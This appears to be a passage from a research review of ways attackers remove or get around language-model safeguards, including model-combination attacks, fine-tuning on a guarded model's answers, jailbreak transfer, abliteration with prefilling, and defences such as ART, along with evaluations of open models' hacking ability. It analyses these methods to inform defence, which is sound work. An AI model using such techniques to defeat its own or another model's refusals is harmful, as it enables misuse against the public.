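Some harmful tasks can be split into a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that looks harmful. An attacker can have a strong closed model do the difficult part and a weak open model do the rest. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this with code that contains a deliberate security flaw. A Claude 3 model wrote a secure program, and an open-weight model then added the flaw.

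Claude 3 Opus never produced the flawed program by itself, and Llama 2 70B did so at most 3% of the time. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, the largest gain in this experiment. Adding Opus raised the success rate of the open model Mistral 7B from 24% to 50%, but raised the larger Mixtral's only from 25% to 31% and Llama 2 13B's from 0% to 4%. Adding a stronger model helps most when the weak model will do the harmful step and can edit code competently, but can't write the whole program.

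For tasks with no obvious harmless part, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose related harmless tasks, gave them to the strong model, and let the weak model use its solutions as examples. On a set of hacking scripts, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the tasks in both experiments, and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the change.

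No model's safeguards failed in these experiments. The closed model received only harmless requests and answered them properly, so training it to refuse more reliably would not have helped. Its provider could look for suspicious patterns across requests but would not see the harmful step, which ran on the attacker's machine.

An attacker can also use the strong model to train the weak one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, started with open models that had already undergone abliteration. They fine-tuned these models on a closed model's answers to harmless questions from a neighbouring area of science, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

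$$\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is a model's score, $W$ is the weak model before training, $F$ is the same model after training, and $S$ is the strong model without safeguards. With Llama 3.3 70B as the weak model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong one, training closed about 39% of the gap. The gap narrowed further with stronger teacher models and more data. Once the open model is trained, the attacker no longer needs the closed one, so the provider can't end the misuse by banning them.

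Training on openly harmful material still worked better, so the closed model's safeguards had reduced the danger without eliminating it. The scores are also an imperfect guide to whether the instructions would work. Human experts agreed with the grading method's preferences 88% of the time, but a single error can ruin a chemical procedure, and the method lowered the score for only about half of the errors that Kaunismaa and colleagues deliberately inserted.

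### Practising on an open model

Attackers can also use an open model to develop attacks on a closed one. They search for a request that jailbreaks the open model, using gradients and as many attempts as they like, and then send that request to the closed model. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) describes this as common practice in research on closed models. The attack works when the two models share a weakness, and recent results differ widely on how often they do.

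*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an attack optimised on a seven-billion-parameter open model that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. In preliminary tests for *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attacks that worked on open models succeeded 21% of the time on closed ones. Rates were much higher in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), where the lowest for a closed model was 52%, on Claude Haiku 4.5. The papers used different attacks and test requests, so their figures can't show whether closed models are becoming more or less vulnerable.

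Attacks tuned too closely to the model they were developed on may transfer less well to other models. *JailBound* (2026) compared two sets of requests optimised on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The set that scored highest on that model transferred worse than the other set, which was chosen for how sensitive the model's safety behaviour was to small changes. Transfer was weakest to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, stronger to Gemini models and strongest to several open models.

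An attack developed against one set of filters can also work against another. McKenzie and colleagues prepared a staged attack on a stand-in system whose weights they controlled, then used it on their strongest filters. It succeeded on 33% of requests, less than half the rate of the direct attack, but it needed only 15 hours of computing and 40 attempts per request on the real target, so a provider would have had far less chance to notice it. The test somewhat favored the attacker because the researchers chose the best candidates by checking them against each filter separately. They expect the transferred attack to fail against filters that check an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's now do.

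The researchers advise providers to keep their filters private and to avoid releasing closely related models with open weights. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a smaller version of its closed model may be giving attackers a good way to practise attacking the closed one.

### Which combinations need weights

None of the four kinds of combination requires access to the weights by definition. A combined attack requires it only if some part of the attack changes the model in a way that no provider sells as a service.

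| Combination | Kind | Least access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Several prompt techniques in one request | Chain | Chat API |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Chain | Fine-tuning API |
| Abliteration, then prefilling | Chain | Full weights |
| Best of many prompts | Choice | Chat API |
| Best of many abliterated models | Choice | Full weights |
| Separate attacks on filters and model | Staged | Chat API |
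| Fine-tuning with supplied documents | Staged | Fine-tuning API |
| Strong and weak model sharing a task | Division of work | Chat API for both, if the weak model complies |
| Weak model trained on a strong model's answers | Division of work | Fine-tuning API for the weak model, chat API for the strong one |
| Gradient search on one model, attack on another | Division of work | Full weights of the practice model, chat API for the target |

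Combined attacks that need only a fine-tuning API are becoming harder to carry out without the weights, because providers screen training data and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Providers can still filter and log combined attacks that need only a chat API, and ban the users who attempt them.

Someone who downloads a model has fewer safeguards to defeat because they can run it without external filters. If refusal is the only safeguard left, one attack may be enough. Combining attacks matters more when the developer has also kept dangerous knowledge out of the model, because the attacker must then both supply that knowledge and make the model willing to use it.

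## When combining attacks helps and when it weakens them

An attacker who holds the weights can combine abliteration and prefilling, which both weaken refusals, by editing the model and then writing the opening of its answers. Kuo and colleagues compared this combination with each attack alone. It succeeded about twice as often as abliteration alone against one version of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but little more than half as often against another version.

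### Abliteration with prefilling

The experiment used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Kuo and colleagues tested three versions of each model: as released, with SEAM (which makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model), and with TAR (which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training). They trained both safeguards themselves, and their TAR training rehearsed attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work on hazardous knowledge, so the results apply to a lighter version of TAR.

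Prefilling used the same opening for every request. Abliteration used a full best-of-$N$ search through 48 to 96 edited models, depending on the number of layers. To combine the attacks, the researchers began the edited models' answers with that opening. The table shows success rates on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column is a prediction, explained below.

| Test set | Added safeguard | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both | Predicted if independent |
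|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 20% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 6% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 9% | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| AdvBench | None | 10% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 7% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13% | 62% | 43% | 67% |
| HarmBench | None | 11% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 10% | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 27% | 33% | 38% | 51% |

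The two attacks together beat the better single attack in five of the nine cases, by 1 to 5 points. They tied once and lost three times, by 6, 8 and 19 points. The gains are small and not very reliable. The largest, on HarmBench with TAR, assumes a figure of 33% for abliteration alone, but the paper also reports 77%. If 77% is right, the five-point gain becomes a 39-point loss.

Abliteration alone succeeded on 97% of AdvBench requests against the model with no added safeguard, so a second attack could add at most three percentage points. This ceiling effect makes it hard to measure how much a second attack helps when the first is already strong.

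The smaller models left more room. These results are all for BeaverTails.

| Model | Added safeguard | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | None | 30% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| Llama 1B | SEAM | 14% | 38% | 61% | 47% |
| Llama 1B | TAR | 3% | 16% | 11% | 19% |
| Llama 3B | None | 37% | 59% | 89% | 74% |
| Llama 3B | SEAM | 20% | 41% | 80% | 53% |
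| Llama 3B | TAR | 3% | 22% | 13% | 24% |
| Qwen | None | 27% | 70% | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen | SEAM | 34% | 16% | 63% | 45% |
| Qwen | TAR | 2% | 26% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma | None | 20% | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemma | SEAM | 16% | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Gemma | TAR | 4% | 76% | 66% | 77% |

On the three-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the opening raised success from 41% to 80% with SEAM but cut it from 22% to 13% with TAR. The effect also depended on the model, since adding the opening slightly lowered success on Gemma with SEAM and slightly raised it on Qwen with TAR.

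### Comparing the pair with independent attacks

Beating the better single attack is a low bar, because two attacks that work on different requests would clear it without helping each other at all. A common yardstick asks what would happen if they were independent. Let the attacks succeed on shares $a$ and $b$ of the requests. If success with one says nothing about success with the other, both fail on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$, and at least one succeeds on

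$$1-(1-a)(1-b)=a+b-ab$$

For the three-billion-parameter model with SEAM, this gives $0.20+0.41-0.20\times0.41=0.528$, or 53%, and the pair reached 80%. With TAR, the formula gives $0.03+0.22-0.03\times0.22=0.243$, or 24%, and the pair reached 13%. A result well above the prediction suggests synergy, meaning that the attacks make each other more effective. A result below the better single attack shows interference, meaning that one attack makes the other less effective. If the result falls between those two levels, the attacks may just overlap. Across the 21 cases in the two tables, the pair exceeded the prediction nine times and fell short twelve times.

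The formula gives a rough baseline, partly because two attacks may succeed on the same easy requests, as repeated tries of one attack may. Trying each attack separately will then succeed less often than the formula predicts, even though neither attack interferes with the other.

A different kind of overlap can make two attacks look synergistic when their effects only add up. This can happen when both weaken the same refusal. For example, a model might refuse six requests with strengths of 1 to 6. If prefilling overcomes refusals of strength up to 2, abliteration up to 3, and the two together up to 5, then prefilling alone succeeds on two requests and abliteration alone on three. The combination succeeds on five, or 83%, while the formula predicts 67%.

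The three-billion-parameter Llama model with no added safeguard answered 16% of the requests harmfully before any attack, and those requests count toward both single-attack rates. If they would have succeeded under any attack, the prediction for that model should be about 69% instead of 74%.

The single-attack rates are also measured differently. The rate for abliteration is the best of dozens of edited models, while the rate for prefilling comes from one opening. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have mismatches like this. They liken them to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. When the two attacks are combined, the opening is tried on every edited model, which may account for some of the apparent synergy.

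A cruder check uses only the upper limit for a choice between two attacks, $a+b$, which holds however their successes overlap. For the three-billion-parameter model with SEAM, that limit is 61%. The pair's 80% means that at least 19% of the requests gave way to the combination and to neither attack as Kuo and colleagues ran it. The same subtraction gives at least 13% for Qwen with SEAM and 9% for the smallest Llama with SEAM. (A second set of figures for that last model differs a lot, but it points even more strongly to synergy.)

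Interference has a similar lower bound. On AdvBench, adding the opening made the attack fail on at least 19% of requests where abliteration alone had succeeded against the eight-billion-parameter TAR model. So both effects appear in this experiment, and some are too large to be rounding or small differences between runs.

### Pairs of prompt changes

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested far more combinations, though only of changes to the wording of a request. They combined 12 simple techniques, such as translating a request, paraphrasing it or setting it in a story, into 132 ordered pairs of different techniques. They had a language model apply every pair to 520 AdvBench requests, then sent the rewritten requests to three older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

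A pair had to pass two tests. One was that both changes had to survive in the final text, since a pair that loses one of its changes is really a single attack. Classifiers checked for traces of each change, and agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on 266 examples. For each model, the researchers counted the requests on which both changes survived and dropped the pairs that fell below the median.

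To pass the second test, the pair had to succeed more often than either technique did alone on the requests where both changes had survived. An answer counted as a success only if one classifier labeled it unsafe and another classified it as doing what the original request asked.

Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. None passed on all three models.

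Much of the apparent benefit of combining techniques came from one strong technique, fictional framing. Used alone, it succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, while the average for all 12 techniques was 7% to 15%. Adding it after a weaker technique often raised success above the weaker technique's own rate, but the result was still below framing alone. Comparing each pair only with its first technique would therefore have made many combinations look successful.

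The order of the techniques also mattered. Scrambling the characters of a request first usually left text that the second technique could not build on, and in most of these pairs no request kept both changes. Changes to a request's argument were more likely to remain after the second technique was applied. Even when both changes remained, the attack could still fail. In one group of pairs, an average of 338 requests kept both changes, and the attack worked on under 1% of them.

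The 5% to 14% figure is probably slightly too high for these chains, because any positive difference counted, however small. In the median pair on the DeepSeek model, both changes survived on 134 requests, so a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about two points. The researchers also compared a pair's success on the requests where both changes survived with each technique's success on all 520, and those requests may have been easier or harder than the rest.

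Bugnot and colleagues deliberately tested naive attackers, who apply two techniques in a fixed order and never adjust. Wei and colleagues got much better results in 2023 by chaining techniques chosen to exploit two different weaknesses in safety training. Combining two techniques blindly will usually fail, but that is weak evidence about attackers who choose them for a reason or test them first.

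### Why a second attack can hurt

There is direct evidence for only some of the possible explanations. Bugnot and colleagues found that one change to a prompt can destroy another, and that the order of the changes matters. Neither finding carries over easily to combining abliteration with prefilling. Abliteration edits the weights before the model processes any input, so only one order is possible, and the prefilled opening can't undo the edit.

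Another explanation is that the two attacks act on the same mechanism, so once abliteration has removed a refusal, prefilling has nothing left to remove. This fits the results near the ceiling. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It describes models trained to resist both attacks together. When the researchers left prefilled openings out of the training of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average harm score after abliteration rose from 0.05 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against prefilling had evidently helped against abliteration too. A shared mechanism would explain why the second attack adds little, but not a loss of 19 points.

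Combining attacks could weaken them by making the model's answers worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) separated willingness to answer from ability by testing prompt attacks on a model with no safety training and on harmless questions. The attacks that made a safety-trained model more willing to answer tended to make answers worse in both settings. Two attacks might lower answer quality more than one, so that the model complies but writes something the judge doesn't recognise as harmful.

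Kuo and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers that the pair produced, but they did test abliteration alone. It made the eight-billion-parameter TAR model worse at following ordinary instructions, and the pair's largest loss was on that model, so damage from the edit may explain part of that loss. It can't explain all of the pair's losses, because abliteration made the SEAM model better at following ordinary instructions, and the pair still lost 6 to 8 points there on two test sets.

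The fixed opening may also suit some requests badly. Prefilling alone slightly lowered success in several cases, such as from 6% to 3% on the three-billion-parameter TAR model, where combining it with abliteration also did worse than abliteration alone. But on AdvBench, prefilling raised success against the larger TAR model from 4% to 13%, and the combination did worst of all there. Kuo and colleagues used only one opening. Testing openings written for each request, like those Struppek and colleagues used, could show how much of the interference comes from the wording.

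Errors by the judge could also explain part of the loss. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60% of requests, but the judge detects 95% of the harmful answers from the first and only 80% from the second, whose answers read oddly. The measured success rates will be 57% and 48%, a nine-point difference caused entirely by the judge. Automatic judges are accurate enough to measure large differences, but their results are doubtful when the difference is small. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study that measured judges' agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One widely used judge scored 0.61, and judges fine-tuned for the task scored about 0.81.

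Kuo and colleagues' own results show how much measured attack success can depend on the way it is measured. In their main experiment, abliteration succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests against the eight-billion-parameter Llama with TAR. In a later experiment, which used a different judge and a held-out part of the same data, it succeeded on 83%. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the 57-point gap is three times the largest interference effect in the tables.

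### Why interference gives little protection

The fall to 13% affects only an attacker who always uses both attacks. Someone with the weights can run the edited model with and without the opening and keep the better answer. On the three-billion-parameter TAR model, this would succeed on at least 22% of requests, the rate for abliteration alone, and at most 35%, the sum of the two rates.

Attackers can also test in advance whether the opening helps. A trial on a few dozen requests would show that it helps greatly against SEAM on one model but weakens the attack against TAR. They can then leave it out of all later attacks on TAR.

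When attempts are limited, adding a variant to an attack leaves fewer tries for each one. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count a request as answered if any try of any variant works, but they hold the total number of queries fixed to reflect the price of queries and the risk of detection. If an attack works 2% of the time on each independent try, spending half of 100 tries on a combination that never works cuts the chance of at least one success from 87% to 64%. Attackers who don't know which attacks interfere with each other are therefore at a disadvantage mainly on an API, because with a private copy of the model they can run more tries.

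Damage to the answers is not a dependable safeguard either, even where it is the reason combined attacks interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues found that prompt attacks damaged the answers of more capable Claude models less, and they conclude that developers should not rely on such damage when arguing that a frontier model is safe. They studied one family of models and used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Their reasoning still applies to combined attacks, since a developer can't know beforehand which combinations an attacker will find that work without damaging the answers.

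### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Developers can instead train a model to keep refusing after an attack. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which does for abliteration what TAR does for fine-tuning. During training, the program abliterates each layer of the model in turn and picks the layer where the edit makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely after that edit. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\tilde\theta$ the edited ones. Each step is

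$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\gamma_1\nabla_{\tilde\theta}L_{\mathrm{ar}}(\tilde\theta)+\gamma_2\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{ret}}(\theta)\big)$$

The loss $L_{\mathrm{ar}}$ is high when the edited model assigns high probability to harmful answers, and $L_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is high when the unedited model assigns low probability to safe answers. The coefficients $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance between the two losses. Like TAR, the method computes a gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

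On the small Gemma model, ART lowered the success of both abliteration and the pair, whether or not the model had another safeguard.

| Added safeguard | Abliteration, without ART | Abliteration, with ART | Both attacks, without ART | Both attacks, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

Before ART, adding prefilling to abliteration raised the success rate by three points in the table's first row and lowered it in the other two. After ART, the combination beat abliteration alone in all three rows. Its lead in the first row grew to 18 points, even though prefilling alone now worked on only 5% of requests, so at least 13% of requests succeeded only with the combination. ART had weakened abliteration, which left more room for improvement and produced partial refusals that the prefilled opening could overcome.

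This changes how effective the defence looks. A developer who tested only abliteration would report that ART had cut abliteration's success rate by 44 points. For an attacker who could choose the best attack in the table, the success rate would fall by 29 points, from 96% to 67%. With SEAM, the same attacker's success rate would fall from 80% to 68%.

ART also made the Gemma model with no other safeguard refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. But adding ART to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

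On the eight-billion-parameter Llama, ART alone reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at 77%. With ART added to TAR, abliteration succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%. Kuo and colleagues report no results for prefilling or combined attacks on this model, and they say that no defence they tested brought success rates down to the level of a model under no attack.

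Brugere and colleagues later tested ART alone on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, against four methods of editing out refusal and against prefilling, each applied separately. Averaged over all models and attacks, ART lowered the harm score from 0.50 to 0.35, a much smaller effect than on the Gemma model, although the scores aren't directly comparable. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, ART cut the score for standard abliteration from 0.80 to 0.16 but made prefilling more effective, raising its score from 0.10 to 0.30.

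On the smallest Llama model, ART appeared to do very well, scoring 0.07 or less under all five attacks. But only 67% of that model's replies dealt with the question, compared with 99% for the original. It often answered both harmful and harmless requests by claiming not to understand. The researchers followed up on 163 evasive replies to harmful requests and got no harmful answer, so the evasion did protect against misuse, but it also made the model less useful to everyone else.

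These researchers compared ART with their own defence, INSEP, which trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests no longer differ along the direction that abliteration removes, while the model still refuses by other means. Models trained with INSEP had an average harm score of 0.08, and most still gave coherent, direct answers.

Other defences pursue the same goal differently. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to give longer refusals that discuss the topic and explain the decision, which spreads out the refusal signal. Three small models trained this way still refused more than 90% of the time after abliteration. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in rounds. Each round disables every refusal mechanism found so far and makes the model learn a new one. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal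 Aliases* (Truong, 2026) hides the refusal signal behind random substitutes. This raised refusal scores after abliteration by 2 points on one model and 15 on another. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, the defence left several models incoherent.

A defence against two attacks leaves the attacker free to use a third. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model scored 0.72 with the INSEP defence, 0.76 with the ART defence and 0.73 with no defence.

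## What tests of recent open-weight models have found

How dangerous a release is depends on how capable the model is, how easily people can remove its safeguards, and what they then do with it. A result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that loses its refusals immediately may still lack the knowledge to help anyone do serious harm, and a capable model without refusals may lead to little damage if criminals have easier methods. Most of the experiments described so far measure how easily refusals can be removed. Tests of recent releases also measure capability, especially at hacking, but there is little evidence about actual harm.

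### A developer's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to try to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, the first major case of a developer doing this to its own model before release. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model will behave after an attacker retrains it.

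The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then tried to make the model more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist questions. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 problems from security competitions. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

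They compared the result with three open models as released (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 with jailbreaks.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with web access. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the harmful training.

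The hacking training barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because it managed its time and tools badly or gave up too soon.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

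Only gpt-oss received the harmful training, so the other open models could probably have scored higher too. This made the comparison uneven, but it makes the conclusion safer. The conclusion about how capable gpt-oss itself could become is less secure, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking problems if given 367 tries at each. They note that so many tries might suit someone searching for flaws in private, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, though it published enough for outsiders to see where the test was weak.

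The way OpenAI reduced its biology data may explain why filtering seemed not to work in gpt-oss. Besides filtering out hazardous text, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini was trained without that cut, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology after both models lost their refusals. Halving a dataset leaves a model much more to learn from than removing every document a filter flags, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

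Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one was a clear step up from the last. Their reassuring result depended on gpt-oss being weak at hacking and no better than o3 at biology, so it does not apply to stronger models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Two government institutes have measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate in July 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed individual models. Both express the gap as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches its scores.

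AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model 70 tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested the models on long simulated network attacks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, the leading open model at the time, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

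| Tester and test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |

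DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than a closed model released seven months earlier, and that closed model was not the best of its time. The upper figure of seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open models in general. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They include no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they don't show how a model would do against a well-guarded network.

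AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

Open models that are only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models are improving quickly. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected users, scored 57.2%. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made.

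Another open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading models by a similar margin. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together shortly before the planned release of its weights and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

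GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced three weeks later, was much more capable. In September, CAISI scored it at 61.1% on ExploitBench and placed it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

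Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost level with a leading closed model, while CAISI found it well behind, with a score of 61.1% on ExploitBench against 100% for the best US model. Vonk attributes part of the difference to scoring. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete attacks. But the choice of comparison model probably matters more. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, and CAISI compared it with the best US models available in September. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57.2% that CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July, although CAISI may have changed its scoring between the two tests. If the scores are comparable, both studies show an open model reaching the level of Mythos Preview about four months later.

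On Anthropic's other test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on six, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic sees this result as crossing a threshold. Four successes are few, but other testers also found a large improvement over GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That figure counts an attack as completed if any attempt succeeded, so it shows what the model can do but not how reliably.

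These comparisons measure what the models can do more than what an attacker can actually use. CAISI tested the US models' abilities with their external filters switched off, a version the public can't get. Anyone able to pay for the computers can use GLM-5.3's full abilities. For an attacker without special access, the open model may be the stronger tool even though it is months behind.

### How easily the safeguards come off

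CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals, but only with prompts. It wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests and tried them both on their own and with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

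GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked it, without openly malicious wording, to develop working attacks step by step. Its refusals evidently depended a good deal on how a request was worded, so someone could get that kind of help without attacking the model. Safeguards also hardly interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after being asked again a few times.

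CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test versions with refusals edited out. A good score on a test that omits those versions is better evidence about the safety of a hosted copy than of a downloaded one, which users can modify.

Anthropic edited GLM-5.3's weights and tested three ways around the model's refusals in simulated settings, 50 times per variant. It reported success rates from 64% to 100%. Fasano and colleagues say that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, and Vonk's breakdown shows that they failed for different reasons.

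| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Access needed | Result with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting the attack as an authorised exercise | 64% | Chat API | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | 92% | Prefilling, through an API or a private copy | The API does not allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | Full weights | Attackers do not have the weights |

Only the cover story tests both models' safeguards against the same attack. In the other two rows, Claude is protected because an attacker can't perform the operation on it. That benefits Anthropic's customers and the public, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained more durable refusals. Anthropic's external filters may also have contributed to the cover-story result.

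The cover story that reached 64% on GLM-5.3 doesn't require the weights, because an attacker could use it through any chat service that offered the model without strong filters. Access to the weights therefore accounts for at most the rise from 64% to 100%, though it also means no one else is there to notice the attack. The difference between prefilling, at 92%, and abliteration, at 100%, is small, only four runs if each figure comes from 50.

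After abliteration, GLM-5.3 refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200, so most of the money probably went on finding out what worked. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

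These results provide some of the missing evidence on tampering with very large models. Tampering weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, more than four times as many as the largest model in TamperBench.

They also affect how to interpret OpenAI's worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who spent at least a million dollars, mainly to make gpt-oss more capable, but the extra training barely improved its hacking. If a model is already capable when it is released, an attacker can skip that training and only has to remove the refusals, which costs a few thousand dollars or less.

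Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if readers conclude that open ones are unsafe. It describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Any safeguards Z.ai added did not withstand the edit. Anthropic's capability measurements have support from CAISI, which has no product to sell. Its success rates against the safeguards have less outside support, but they are consistent with earlier results from abliteration and prefilling on many other models.

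### Evidence of actual misuse

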